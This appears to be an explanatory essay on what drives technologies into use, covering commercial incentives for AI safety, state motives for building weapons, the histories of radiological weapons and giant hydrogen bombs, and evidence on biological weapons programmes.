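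Gwern's forecast also had no date. In 2016 people already wanted AI that would act for them rather than just advise them, but they had to wait about ten years for AI that could do so in many kinds of work. They got it because the technology became much more feasible, since demand hardly changed in that time. Someone who had relied on his argument in 2017 to plan for agents by 2019 would have been wrong about almost everything they needed to prepare for, even though they were right about the market.

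### How the AI market affects safety

Companies can sell agents to different kinds of customers, who do not all want the same degree of safety. The CNAS study, published in May 2026, draws on dozens of confidential interviews with companies, investors, officials and researchers. It considers three American security interests: preventing misuse, keeping AI systems reliable and controllable, and staying ahead of rivals such as China.

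Businesses and governments should demand safer and more reliable AI than consumers do. A power company that lets an AI system run its equipment faces lawsuits and a ruined reputation if the system fails, so it will want to know how the system behaves. Governments bear more of the harm from a national disaster than any other buyer, though they may also press companies to loosen safeguards for military and police work. Consumers worry about thieves getting their data, but they have little reason to pay for a chatbot that is harder for strangers to use in an attack on the electricity grid. Companies that sell to consumers also earn money by holding people's attention, which has little to do with reliability.

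The risk from AI that a company builds for its own use is harder to judge. Fewer people have access to it, which reduces the risk of misuse, but no outside customers inspect it. The company may also decide that a model it never plans to release can have weaker safeguards, and that model could then leak.

Industry insiders generally expect businesses to become AI companies' largest source of revenue, which would be good for safety. Anthropic already earns most of its revenue from businesses, and OpenAI projects that they will provide about 40 per cent of its revenue by 2030. But according to Census Bureau surveys that CNAS cites, only 18 per cent of American businesses used AI for any purpose in spring 2026. Cautious customers adopt AI more slowly, so those who care most about safety may have less influence on the product than less careful customers who buy sooner.

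The number of sellers matters too. A monopolist could control access to dangerous capabilities and would have no competitor to hurry it, but society would depend on it so heavily that a government might be unable to regulate it. With very many sellers, none could abuse such a position, but criminals would be able to get the technology and safeguards would be harder to afford. Safeguards reportedly use 5 to 16 per cent of the computing needed to run leading models, so a company that spends $1 billion on running its models could save $50 million to $160 million by dropping them. CNAS thinks the market will most likely have a few large companies, few enough for officials to gather in one room. Even that might not be safe, because the companies may race one another and cut corners.

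The CNAS study's most useful idea for a forecaster is that the same technology may come with different safeguards depending on who its main buyer is. The study offers informed reasoning about scenarios. It does not measure how safety has varied between markets or claim that one market structure makes technology safer than another.

### Whether markets reward safety

The decision rule so far counts a lawsuit as the only penalty for causing harm, which is too pessimistic. An accident can also drive away customers, staff and investors. Suppose the small firm in the example would lose a further 3,000 in future profits if its product caused a disaster. The safeguard would then save it 0.4 per cent of 3,200, or 12.8, which is more than the 10 it costs, so the firm would buy the safeguard without any change in the law. Carlsmith expects pressures of this kind to discourage companies from releasing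 systems they cannot trust. He mentions public backlash, regulation, liability and the danger that a large enough catastrophe would harm the decision-makers themselves.

An AI system that ignores instructions is both unsafe and a bad product, so to that extent companies that compete on usefulness also compete on safety. CNAS suggests that business customers could start a "race to the top", in which developers try to show that their models are the most reliable. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is consistent with this, since a company that sells to cautious businesses has a lot to lose from a reputation for arming hackers. But Anthropic's leaders may simply have been worried, and an outsider cannot easily tell the two explanations apart.

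Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Developers publish model cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks, but these have no standard format and their main readers are technical people. Independent evaluators, such as METR, also write mainly for researchers. CNAS concludes that a business looking for a safe system may buy a riskier one than it wanted, or buy nothing.

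Insurers could in principle check how careful companies are on everyone's behalf, and charge the careful ones lower premiums. So far, some large insurers have instead excluded AI from their general liability policies because they could not work out how large the risks were. Policies designed for AI exist, but the market for them is small. Shavell's model predicts roughly this outcome when insurers cannot observe how much care companies take. Insurers also cannot price a company's liability while it is unclear how courts will divide the blame for an accident between the company that trained a model, the company that built a product on it and the customer who used it.

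Better information would fix only part of this, because customers mostly want protection for themselves. A bank will pay for an agent that does not lose the bank's money. It has much less reason to pay extra for the same model to refuse to help a stranger design a pathogen, since the bank would bear only a tiny share of the harm. The risk of public blame gives developers some reason to add that safeguard anyway, but only if they expect people to trace the harm back to their model. Investigators might never trace a virus designed with an AI model's help to the person who released it, let alone to the model's developer.

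## How defence motives decide what gets built

A defence ministry buys weapons to gain an advantage over a rival or to deny the rival one, so it may fund a project that a company would drop because it no longer expected customers to cover the cost. The ministry may spend for decades on a weapon it never fires and still think the money well spent if nobody attacked. It can also keep the work secret, whereas a company eventually has to advertise. Rivalry between great powers strengthens these tendencies. According to Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, it drives governments to race for military superiority, become paranoid about each other's intentions and build secretive bureaucracies.

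Armed forces have turned down some of the most destructive weapons they were offered, often because they could not think of a good use for them. So even a government that accepts high costs and keeps secrets won't necessarily build a weapon just because it is destructive.

### Military utility

A weapon's military utility depends on whether commanders can control, deliver and rely on it, and even an extremely deadly weapon can fail any of these tests. Commanders need to be able to aim it at a target and know that its effects will stay there rather than drift onto their own troops, which is a worry with biological weapons. They need an aircraft, missile or ship that can deliver it. They also need it to work after years in storage and to behave predictably.

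A new weapon also adds little if the force already owns, or could buy for the same money, something that does the same job better. The very large hydrogen bombs of the Cold War had this problem. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) compares a bomb of 10 megatons (the energy of 10 million tons of TNT) with one of 100 megatons. Exploded at the best height, the smaller bomb does medium blast damage out to 9.4 miles and the larger one out to 20.3 miles. Those distances give areas of about 280 and 1,290 square miles, so ten times the energy damages less than five times the area. The larger bomb also weighs roughly ten times as much, so an air force could instead carry ten of the smaller bombs, damage about 2,800 square miles and choose ten separate targets. The smaller bombs have less of an advantage in heat damage, which increases more with bomb size than blast damage does.

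Laboratory time is also limited. In 1961 Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told President Kennedy that a crash programme to build a 100-megaton bomb would interfere with other programmes. The next year he warned the defence secretary that very large bombs would take much more effort than any weapon the commission had made, and he wanted an explicit order from the president before starting.

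Governments also treat harm to other people differently than companies do. A company can ignore damage it will never have to pay for. An armed force wants to harm its enemy, fears harm to its own side, and tends to consider harm to other countries mainly when it might lose allies or public support as a result. Governments can therefore tolerate terrible weapons, but they have more reason than a company with few assets to avoid a weapon that might also harm their own side.

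### Five explanations for new weapons

Governments don't always judge weapons on their merits. *Death Dust*, a history of radiological weapons by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, sorts scholars' explanations for new weapons into five groups: outside threats, bureaucratic politics, technical breakthroughs, resources and organisation, and prestige. Suppose engineers think they could build cheap underwater drones that find and follow submarines. Each explanation would lead a forecaster to look for different evidence about whether a government will build them.

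Scholars have most often argued that states arm because rivals threaten them, and that they copy or counter what those rivals build. Potter and colleagues cite Stephen Rosen's point that military intelligence links rivals' programmes, so a state reacts to what its spies report, whether or not the report is right. If outside threats are the main influence, the country with the most to fear from enemy submarines will build the drones first, and its rival will respond soon after finding out.

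Bureaucratic politics could produce a different result. Morton Halperin and Graham Allison argued that policy results from bargaining between officials and organisations with their own interests, and that the outcome is often bad for the government as a whole. A navy run by submariners might underfund the drone project, while a coastguard that wants a larger role might push for it. A forecaster would need to know which organisations' budgets would grow from the project.

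Other scholars start with the technology. Scientists and engineers often think of a weapon before any officer asks for it, and then look for a sponsor. In that case, the drones will appear when a laboratory has a promising design and someone persuasive to promote it.

To adopt a weapon, a state needs the resources to pay for it and the organisational ability to change how its forces work. Michael Horowitz uses both requirements to explain how military technology spreads. If drones are cheap but make most of a navy's training obsolete, a small, young navy might adopt them before a rich, old one. Potter and colleagues think Horowitz's theory explains how weapons spread better than it explains why anyone first decided to adopt them.

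Some states also want weapons for prestige, as signs that they are modern or powerful. Brad Roberts found that status drove newly independent countries to acquire conventional weapons in the early 1960s, but that it did not explain why states pursued chemical or biological ones. Drones that nobody can see would bring little prestige, so a government seeking it would probably buy missiles instead.

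All five explanations can be true of the same weapon, so they are easy to apply after it is built but hard to use for prediction. Potter and colleagues concede that the field has no robust theory that can predict new weapons in general, and that its findings often contradict one another. A forecaster can still use the explanations by checking how many apply to a technology. One backed only by enthusiastic scientists is much less likely to be built than one also backed by a frightened government and an agency that wants to run it.

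### Weapons from below and from above

The same influences may act in a different order in different countries. Evangelista's 1988 study of American and Soviet nuclear weapons, *Innovation and the Arms Race*, found that new American weapons usually started with company or government researchers and military officers, while in the centralised Soviet system, leaders initiated them in response to foreign developments.

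Evangelista divided the American and Soviet processes into five stages each. An American weapon started with a "technocratic initiative", in which researchers or officers proposed it. They then sought support from colleagues ("consensus building") and from a wider audience, such as Congress ("promotion"). They needed an "open window", often an alarming event abroad, before they could get "high-level endorsement". The Soviet process began with "stifled initiative", because secrecy and hierarchy made it hard for scientists to press a new idea. Institutes might take "preparatory measures", such as background research, but little more happened until there was a "high-level response" to a development abroad. "Mobilization" and "mass production" followed.

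The American pattern gives a forecaster early but unreliable warning, because most of the many weapons people propose are never built. Under the Soviet pattern, the best early sign of a new weapon was often an American weapon, because little else was visible until the leaders decided, and the state then moved quickly.

These are only tendencies, even for the two countries that Evangelista studied. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, apparently asked his nuclear scientists to suggest tests, and one of them proposed a 100-megaton bomb. Khrushchev loved the idea, but it seems to have originated with the scientist.

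### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. States took up the idea first, although most recent discussion concerns terrorists and "dirty bombs". State planners considered using such weapons to kill large numbers of people, to keep an enemy out of an area, or for sabotage. Potter and colleagues examined the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, Egypt and Iraq. The Americans, the Soviets and the Iraqis tested radiological weapons, but there is no evidence that any country deployed them.

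In May 1941 an American science-fiction magazine published a story by Robert Heinlein about radioactive dust as a weapon. The same month, a US government committee on uranium listed three possible military uses of nuclear fission. *Death Dust*, Kaplan's interview with three of the researchers, reports that radioactive material came first on the list, ahead of engines for submarines and "violently explosive bombs". American and British commanders feared that Germany was developing radiological weapons and took precautions when planning the invasion of Normandy.

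Scientists then persuaded the military's technical officials to run an American programme, which included tests and lasted until about 1954. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, seems to have taken an early interest. But the programme's supporters never won over the armed services, Congress or the White House. In Evangelista's terms, they completed the initiative stage and some of the consensus building, but failed at promotion. A Soviet threat might have given them their open window, but American intelligence agencies did not know that the Soviet Union had its own programme.

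In 1941 some Soviet scientists suggested using the poisonous effects of fission as a weapon, but their superiors rejected the idea. Active work began in 1947, in large part because of intelligence that the Americans were interested in such weapons. Bidgood thinks the Soviets probably overestimated that interest (*The Little-Known History of Radiological Weapons*, International Security podcast, 2021). Tests of prototypes harmed some of the people who carried them out. The programme had faded by about 1958, after the Americans had stopped theirs and its senior Soviet supporters were gone.

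Britain began to explore radiological weapons as early as 1940. It appears to have started a development programme in 1948, according to the Luxembourg Forum's *It's time to prohibit radiological weapons*. British interest had almost ended by the time the country tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1952. By then, even advocates of radiological weapons accepted that chemical and nuclear weapons were better. A Lowy Institute book review adds that moral concerns contributed to the decision to drop the programme.

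The Egyptian case is much less certain. In the early 1960s Egypt may have tried to make radiological artillery shells, in a project called Ibis, to counter Israel's military use of nuclear energy. Much of the evidence comes from Israeli claims and from Otto Joklik, a self-described arms merchant who was probably working for Israeli intelligence. American officials doubted both. If the programme existed, it depended almost entirely on foreign help and made little progress.

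Iraq certainly had a programme. United Nations inspectors found that Saddam Hussein's government had developed and tested three prototypes in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iran. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran the state's military industry, promoted the work. Potter and colleagues describe Iraq as unusually welcoming to scientists with ideas for new weapons, so a dictatorship need not follow the Soviet pattern. Technical and political obstacles ended the project.

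### Why nobody deployed them

The researchers give several reasons why the Americans and Soviets gave up radiological weapons. The weapons were harder to make and maintain than their supporters had expected, and they did not work very well in tests. Making the material also competed with the production of nuclear bombs. Both countries came to see radiological weapons as less useful than the chemical and nuclear weapons they already had. The Americans also saw little threat from Soviet radiological weapons, and the Soviets lost a reason to continue once the American programme ended.

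Bidgood calls part of this a substitution effect. A state may work on several kinds of weapon of mass destruction at once, but it tends to neglect the others once it has nuclear weapons. This fits the American, Soviet and British cases but cannot explain Egypt or Iraq, because neither ever had a nuclear weapon. Iraq did have chemical weapons, which it used against Iran, so its commanders may have made a similar comparison with chemical weapons instead of nuclear ones.

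Some American critics also opposed the weapons on moral grounds, calling them insidious and comparing them with poison gas. Supporters replied that an army using them to close off an area could warn civilians to leave first. The debate remained limited, perhaps because no armed force came close enough to using the weapons to need rules for them. Bidgood also suggests that military planners may simply prefer weapons that resemble ordinary bombs and bullets.

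Low military utility is therefore a large part of the explanation, but it may not have been enough by itself. Potter and colleagues argue that the outcome was "by no means preordained". If American intelligence had discovered the Soviet programme in 1950, supporters of the American programme would have had a much better argument for funding, even though the weapon would have been no more useful. The researchers conclude that no single theory explains the rise and fall of all five programmes.

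A forecaster in 1950 could easily have wrongly predicted that radiological weapons would be deployed, because the idea was famous, respected scientists liked it, and both superpowers were paying for work on it. Prototypes are usually good evidence that an armed force wants a weapon, but three states tested radiological prototypes and then stopped. Secrecy makes the record incomplete, and there may be other programmes that nobody has found. But a stockpile would be harder to hide for decades than a research project, so the lack of evidence for deployment is some evidence that it didn't happen.

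### Teller's 10-gigaton bomb

Radiological weapons had a plausible military use, such as keeping an enemy out of an area. It is difficult to find one for the bomb that Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, proposed to the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers in July 1954. It would have had a yield of 10,000 megatons, about 670,000 times that of the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

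*In Search of a Bigger Boom* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the minutes of the meeting. One adviser was shocked and said the bomb would contaminate the earth. The chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, called the proposal an "advertising stunt". By a later estimate, such a bomb could have started fires across an area about the size of France. No military target is that large, and the country that used the bomb could not have avoided the fallout.

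According to a colleague, Teller kept a list of imaginary nuclear weapons on a blackboard during the Second World War, with a delivery method for each. For the largest he wrote "Backyard", because it would probably have killed everyone on Earth wherever it exploded and so didn't need to be moved.

Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave the same advisers nearly the opposite advice. He wanted the armed forces to specify exactly which weapons would be useful, so that the laboratories could design those for mass production. He thought the country would hardly need anything larger if it could routinely make 3-megaton bombs that were easy to deliver.

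The first hydrogen bomb design from Teller's own laboratory, Livermore, had just failed its test, and the commission had cancelled another. Wellerstein suspects that ambition drove Teller more than any idea about security. Teller's proposal had a technical idea and an organisation that needed a success, but no military customer.

But Rabi was wrong to treat it purely as a stunt. Livermore worked for several years on a smaller, 1,000-megaton companion to the bomb and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place. In 1958 the head of the US Air Force asked for a study of weapons of 100 to 1,000 megatons. His staff concluded that using a 1,000-megaton weapon might be feasible but was not desirable, because lethal radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's borders. They also doubted that anyone could test one. In 1959 the Air Force put off taking a position.

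Ordinary hydrogen bombs were already frightening enough to deter an attack, and leaders could more credibly threaten to use them than Teller's bomb. Nobody would want to attack a country that could destroy the world in reply, but the enemy would have to believe that the country's leaders were willing to kill their own people.

### Weapons of little use that states wanted anyway

States sometimes build weapons that have little military use. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, later known as Tsar Bomba. Its designers had planned it for 100 megatons and tested it at 50. It was so large that the aircraft had to carry it underneath. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States, and Khrushchev wanted to look strong during a crisis over Berlin. He reportedly said that the bomb should "hang over the capitalists like a sword of Damocles".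 A single frightening explosion served that purpose, even if the bomb would have been a poor weapon in a war.

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist in charge of the project, worried that the fallout would kill people. He had estimated that even a "clean" bomb would cause about 6,600 early deaths per megaton over thousands of years. He changed the design for the test, which halved the yield and greatly reduced the fallout. A designer can evidently limit a weapon's harm even when the leader who ordered it cares more about its size.

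American officials publicly dismissed the Soviet bomb as a political gesture, but Wellerstein shows from declassified files that their own armed forces had wanted something similar for years. In 1957 the commander of the US nuclear bomber force made a 60-megaton bomb his top priority. A government study advised against it, mostly because it would attract bad publicity. In October 1961, days before the Soviet test, scientists at Livermore called for a fresh look at bombs of up to 1,000 megatons. A scientist at another weapons laboratory observed in 1962 that the military would feel good with a few in the stockpile "even though no known targets justify such weapons".

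In March 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, approved a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry. Later that year he told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in such bombs. In the meantime the Limited Test Ban Treaty had become a real possibility. It banned tests in the atmosphere, and a bomb of that size was far too powerful to test underground, so the government had to choose between the treaty and the bombs, and Kennedy preferred the treaty.

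Some of the work continued regardless. The laboratories wanted to be able to test a bomb of 50 to 100 megatons within 90 days if the treaty collapsed. In a 1964 memo, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, asked President Johnson whether they really needed this ability. Someone wrote on the memo that they could probably go slower, but the preparations went ahead. Crews trained with the test equipment for about a decade. In 1976 one laboratory gave the special transporter to NASA, which used it in work on Space Shuttle parachutes.

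Fear of a rival and institutional momentum contributed to this, but the bombs also had some military use. The Defense Department privately thought they were significantly better than smaller ones for destroying deep bunkers. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of military utility, because officials may disparage a weapon they are still trying to get.

*Russia's novel strategic weapons*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, examines five systems, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, and finds that prestige and expected benefits to industry influenced Russia's decision to pursue them. Most of the weapons build on unfinished Soviet projects, perhaps because officials wanted to recover old investments. Fear of American missile defences also influenced the decision, so the weapons are not pure examples of waste. Chatham House warns the United States and NATO against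 copying a weapon just because Russia is developing it.

Low military utility makes a weapon unlikely to enter service in large numbers, but it is much less likely to prevent research, a prototype or one spectacular test. This still limits the danger from most weapons, because a single prototype can't do much damage. The exception is a weapon so destructive that one copy could cause a global catastrophe.

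A preference for useful weapons also doesn't limit how much destruction a country can cause. In 1960 the United States had many thousands of nuclear bombs and warheads that its forces could aim and deliver. Their total yield was about 20,000 megatons, twice that of the bomb that had shocked the advisers six years earlier.

The table compares defence motives with the commercial ones in the previous section.

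| | Commercial motive | Defence motive |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Many buyers, who can usually go elsewhere | Usually one government, sometimes its allies |
| Measure of success | Profit | Advantage over a rival, or protection from one |
| Secrecy | Companies guard their methods but have to advertise the product | Governments may hide a whole programme, or reveal a weapon to frighten a rival |
| Tolerance of indiscriminate harm | High if victims cannot make the company pay and customers do not care | High if the harm falls on an enemy, low if it could reach the state's own side |
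| Response to rivals | Companies copy or undercut products that sell | Governments copy or counter what they think the rival has, sometimes without a clear use for it |
| Spread | Companies sell as widely as the law and the price allow | Governments try to keep the weapon to themselves and their allies, but spies and imitators spread the idea |
| What can stop a project | Weak sales, impatient investors, liability or regulation | A better weapon for the same money, the loss of senior supporters, a fading threat, bad publicity or a treaty |

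## Biological weapons as a test of state demand

Biological weapons use living organisms, or poisons that organisms produce, to cause illness or death. Governments have worked on them for about a century, and biology has advanced a great deal in that time. If states built weapons mainly because science made them possible, the number of biological programmes should have grown as biology advanced. Programmes should have stayed rare if states cared more about military usefulness, because a disease is hard to aim and can spread back to the country that released it.

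### The argument for a revival

Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane expect the danger from biological weapons to grow. In their essay for *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, 2024), a collection from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), they argue that advances in biotechnology make sophisticated weapons easier to engineer and that many states could start a programme if they chose to. A state might want to damage a rival's economy in secret, or to have a deterrent that costs less than nuclear weapons. Covid-19 may have made biological weapons more attractive by showing how much harm a disease can do.

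A state might also arm because it has misread a rival. Civilian and military biologists use much the same knowledge and equipment, so a government cannot easily tell another country's vaccine research from weapons research. If it assumes the research is for weapons and starts its own programme, the rival has a reason to do the same. Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for situations where what one state does to feel safer makes others feel less safe. Advances in biology could therefore start an arms race even if no government wanted the weapons for their own sake.

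AI may add to both states' capability to make biological weapons and the suspicion that they are doing so. In its report on compliance with arms control treaties, the US State Department (2025) judged that China can probably use publicly available AI tools in work relevant to biological weapons. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, counts AI-enabled risks among the threats that the treaty banning these weapons must now address. Both statements concern what has become possible, and neither identifies a state that started a programme because of AI.

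### How many states had programmes

Since 1915, governments and researchers have suspected 44 countries of seeking biological weapons, according to a study that the NTI collection cites. Of these, 18 probably never had a programme, three only considered one, and 23 had one or probably did. Nearly half of the suspicions were therefore wrong or exaggerated.

*Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, *Frontiers in Political Science*, 2025) gives a similar total, about two dozen biological weapons programmes since 1900. The number active at one time peaked at ten in the late 1970s, when genetic engineering was new. Genetic engineering has since become routine, yet the US government now says that only two states have offensive programmes. Adding Iran and China, which the US suspects of lesser violations, would make four.

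Most programmes were also small and short-lived, typically with fewer than 100 staff, and never produced an effective weapon. After the Second World War, most belonged to intelligence or security services that wanted to assassinate opponents. The white-minority governments of Rhodesia and South Africa also used biological agents against guerrillas. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have become able to use biological weapons on a large scale.

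The Soviet programme was far larger than any other, employing tens of thousands of people and lasting more than six decades. Cross and Carus report that it is believed to have developed effective munitions. A forecaster who predicted in 1975 that a typical state would not build a large biological arsenal would have been right but missed the Soviet programme, which mattered most.

### Utility and bureaucracy

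Cross and Carus reject technological determinism, the idea that technology leads states to adopt weapons regardless of politics, money and organisation. They think most states have avoided biological weapons because the weapons have little military use and nearly every country condemns them. They also think recent science has changed neither of these reasons.

The case that biological weapons have little military utility rests largely on how rarely anyone has used them. Only Japan has used them on a large scale, against China during the Second World War, and smaller attacks achieved little or nothing. Biological weapons also make poor deterrents. Khrushchev could frighten his rivals with a giant bomb because he told them about it, but a state that announced a biological arsenal would be admitting that it had broken a treaty. The need for secrecy also prevents the weapons from bringing prestige.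 Finally, nobody could control where a contagious weapon spread, as Covid-19 made clear.

Cross and Carus give more weight to low utility than to moral disgust. They argue that states readily sign treaties against weapons they don't want, and that the number of biological weapons programmes has not risen even though the norm against them has arguably weakened. Michelle Bentley, another contributor to the NTI collection, thinks policymakers have neglected the taboo and should build it into policy. The two explanations are hard to separate because a government that finds a weapon both useless and repellent doesn't need to decide which matters more.

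Two dozen states tried biological weapons even though the weapons were of little use, partly for bureaucratic reasons. Influential scientists, including Frederick Banting, a co-discoverer of insulin, in Canada and the drug-company head George Merck in the United States, promoted several programmes. They knew that biological agents could in theory become weapons but had only vague ideas about how an army would use them. The people running some programmes looked for a military purpose only after work had started. In the United States, unreliable reports of German work helped to justify the programme more than they caused it. Hitler had forbidden offensive work in Germany, but the SS pursued it anyway.

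The timing of the peak is good evidence against the simplest version of technological determinism, but it cannot rule out a revival. Cross and Carus say that intelligence services are largely unable to detect small covert programmes, so some of the apparent decline may be better concealment. They also judge military utility from weapons that states made with older science. They reply that a useful weapon would still need money, facilities, experienced staff and real-world testing, and that AI would help more with some of these than others. They expect states to remain interested in using biological weapons for assassination, sabotage and covert economic attacks. Demand for a small, deniable weapon is therefore much more likely than demand for one that could cause a pandemic.

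### Why the United States stopped and the Soviet Union expanded

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and limited American research to defence. One reason, according to Joy, was that the weapons were hard to create but would be easy for others to copy. Officials also doubted their military value, because the effects would be slow and unpredictable. The United States could threaten to answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Cross and Carus write that Britain and France also gave up biological weapons in favour of nuclear deterrence. Nixon had a political reason too. Critics were attacking the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and he could answer some of them by giving up a weapon he didn't expect to need.

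The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The same material can therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. The convention has no system for monitoring or enforcement.

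The Soviet Union joined the convention and then enlarged its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that did weapons research under the cover of medical work. Soviet officials suspected that the Americans had kept a secret programme. Leading biologists, among them Yuri Ovchinnikov, also told the government that Soviet biology had fallen behind the West and that the new genetics had military uses. Making this case gave scientists a way to get money for a neglected field. Because there were no inspections, the government ran little risk of being caught.

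New science helped expand the Soviet programme, which makes it the best historical case for people who fear a revival. But the United States had better genetics and did not restart its own programme. The Soviet Union also had distrustful leaders, scientists who needed a sponsor, and an existing weapons establishment. Evidence of a Soviet plan to use biological weapons in battle is so scarce that Cross and Carus question whether the armed forces had one. The programme became huge even though the weapons had low military value.

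The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons when it expanded its biological work. This is also hard to reconcile with Bidgood's suggestion, made about radiological weapons, that states neglect other weapons of mass destruction once they have nuclear ones. The American decision fits that pattern, though the United States first kept both nuclear and biological weapons for more than twenty years.

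### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

American officials have used the phrase "poor man's atomic bomb" since the 1960s for the idea that states turn to chemical and biological weapons when they cannot get nuclear ones. If this is right, a forecaster should watch poor countries with nuclear ambitions.

Horowitz and Narang, in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014), tested the idea statistically. They recorded which countries had pursued or possessed each kind of weapon between 1945 and 2000, then estimated how having or seeking one kind changed the chance that a country would start pursuing another. They expressed the results as hazard ratios. A ratio of 2 means that a country with some characteristic is twice as likely to start in a given year as a similar country without it, and a ratio below 1 means it is less likely. The simpler test for biological weapons covered 187 countries and about 7,400 country-years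 (a country-year is one country in one year).

The results seemed to support the idea. States seeking nuclear weapons were about 2.3 times as likely to start pursuing biological weapons, and states that already had nuclear weapons almost never did so. The results for chemical weapons followed the same pattern. Nuclear weapons seemed to satisfy the demand for cheaper biological and chemical weapons.

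In a 2021 doctoral dissertation, *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Poor Toulabi checked the sources behind these data and found many weak allegations. Many came from the US government, and later publications repeated them until they looked like established facts. Horowitz and Narang also did not define "pursuit" or "possession". For example, they listed Afghanistan as pursuing chemical weapons from 1982 to 1994, although the main allegation was that it had let Soviet forces keep and use them there. According to one of their own sources, the Afghan government was highly unlikely to have a chemical capability.

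Poor Toulabi then built a new dataset with explicit definitions and notes on each country, and repeated the tests with the same method. The new dataset covers 1946 to 2010, but the tests stop in 2000 so that the results can be compared with the original ones. Where the evidence was too thin to settle a country's status, Poor Toulabi used the earlier coding, which should favour the original finding.

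| | Horowitz and Narang | Poor Toulabi |
|---|---|---|
| States that pursued biological weapons | 16 | 10 |
| States that possessed biological weapons | 11 | 6 |
| States that pursued chemical weapons | 33 | 17 |
| States that possessed chemical weapons | 31 | 18 |
| Hazard ratio for starting a biological programme if a state has nuclear weapons | Almost 0, significant | 0.8, not significant |
| The same, allowing for wealth, alliances, treaties and other influences | Almost 0, significant | 2.0, not significant |
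| Hazard ratio for starting a biological programme if a state is seeking nuclear weapons | 2.3, significant | 2.6, significant |
| The same, allowing for other influences | 2.0, not significant | 1.6, not significant |

("Significant" means that chance alone would produce so large an effect less than 5 per cent of the time.)

The finding about states with nuclear weapons disappeared in the new data. Poor Toulabi argues that it had resulted from the order in which states acquired the two kinds of weapon. Five of the nine nuclear states in the original data already had biological weapons when they got nuclear ones. A state cannot start a programme it already has, so the test left these five out, and too few nuclear states remained to show whether nuclear weapons had reduced their interest in biological ones.

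The finding about states seeking nuclear weapons changed much less. The dissertation concludes that neither seeking nor having nuclear weapons has a significant effect, but seeking them still has a significant effect in its simpler test. That effect becomes insignificant once the test controls for other influences, as it did in the original study. With only ten states pursuing biological weapons, neither dataset can rule out a moderate effect. The dissertation therefore removes evidence for the idea that biological weapons are a "poor man's atomic bomb", but it does not prove that no state ever thought of them that way.

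The historical argument against the phrase is stronger. States had chemical and biological weapons before anyone had built a nuclear bomb, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France all worked on all three kinds. Neither study found that wealth made a meaningful difference, but both found that a state working on chemical weapons was far more likely to start on biological ones. A chemical programme is therefore a better warning sign than poverty.

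In the new data, members of the Biological Weapons Convention were about a fifth as likely as other states to start a biological programme. States with no interest in the weapons have the least reason to stay out of the convention, so this does not show that joining restrained its members. In a separate analysis that compared combinations of conditions, Poor Toulabi found that states starting chemical or biological programmes for security reasons usually faced a rival that had such weapons or stronger conventional forces. Few were responding to a rival's nuclear weapons.

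### Which states the United States accuses

In its report covering 2024, the US State Department says that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the convention. According to the department, Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and continued to develop it, although Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged it in 1992. North Korea has had some capability since at least the 1960s.

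The findings on Iran and China are weaker. According to the report, Iran has not given up its intention to research biological weapons and could use civilian research to produce them if its leaders asked. The department does not know whether the leaders have ordered anyone to preserve that option. The department reports that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, but it cannot tell whether China eliminated the programme. It is also concerned about research at Chinese military medical institutions.

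These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and American intelligence agencies have erred in both directions on this subject. They badly underestimated the Soviet programme near the end of the Cold War, and before the 2003 invasion of Iraq they reported weapons programmes that Iraq had ended a decade earlier. The report's biological section is also limited to Russia, North Korea, Iran and China, while Poor Toulabi lists Egypt and Israel among the countries with active programmes in 2010. Cross and Carus call the accusations against those two countries credible but dated, and know of no reliable reports that their work continued into this century.

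### Making the weapons less attractive to states

Yassif, Korol and Kane doubt that anyone can deny a state the means to make biological weapons, because many states have the money and trained people, and the equipment also has peaceful uses. They propose to change governments' incentives instead, by making programmes easier to see, attacks easier to trace and penalties for violations heavier. More openness would reduce the risk that one state arms because it has misread another. Better tracing would threaten the deniability that makes a covert weapon useful. It would also make penalties more effective, because a state that expects to go unidentified, like a firm that expects to avoid liability, has little reason to fear even severe ones.

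All three parts of the plan are currently weak. The convention's members have agreed to exchange annual reports on relevant activities, and more than 110 of the 186 members submitted one in 2024. But the US State Department says that North Korea has not reported since 1990, that Russia's reports are misleading and that China has never disclosed its past programme. The United States imposed sanctions on Russian organisations in May 2024, yet construction continued that year at a military institute that was once part of the Soviet programme.

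Other contributors to the NTI collection see further difficulties. Amanda Moodie Muldowney points out that attributing an attack burdens the victim and the wider world as well as the violator, and she expects an effective system of penalties to take a long time to build. Tristan Volpe places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control, because it is spread throughout the civilian economy and its military uses are hard to tell apart from civilian ones. Inspectors would need very intrusive access and might still miss a violation.

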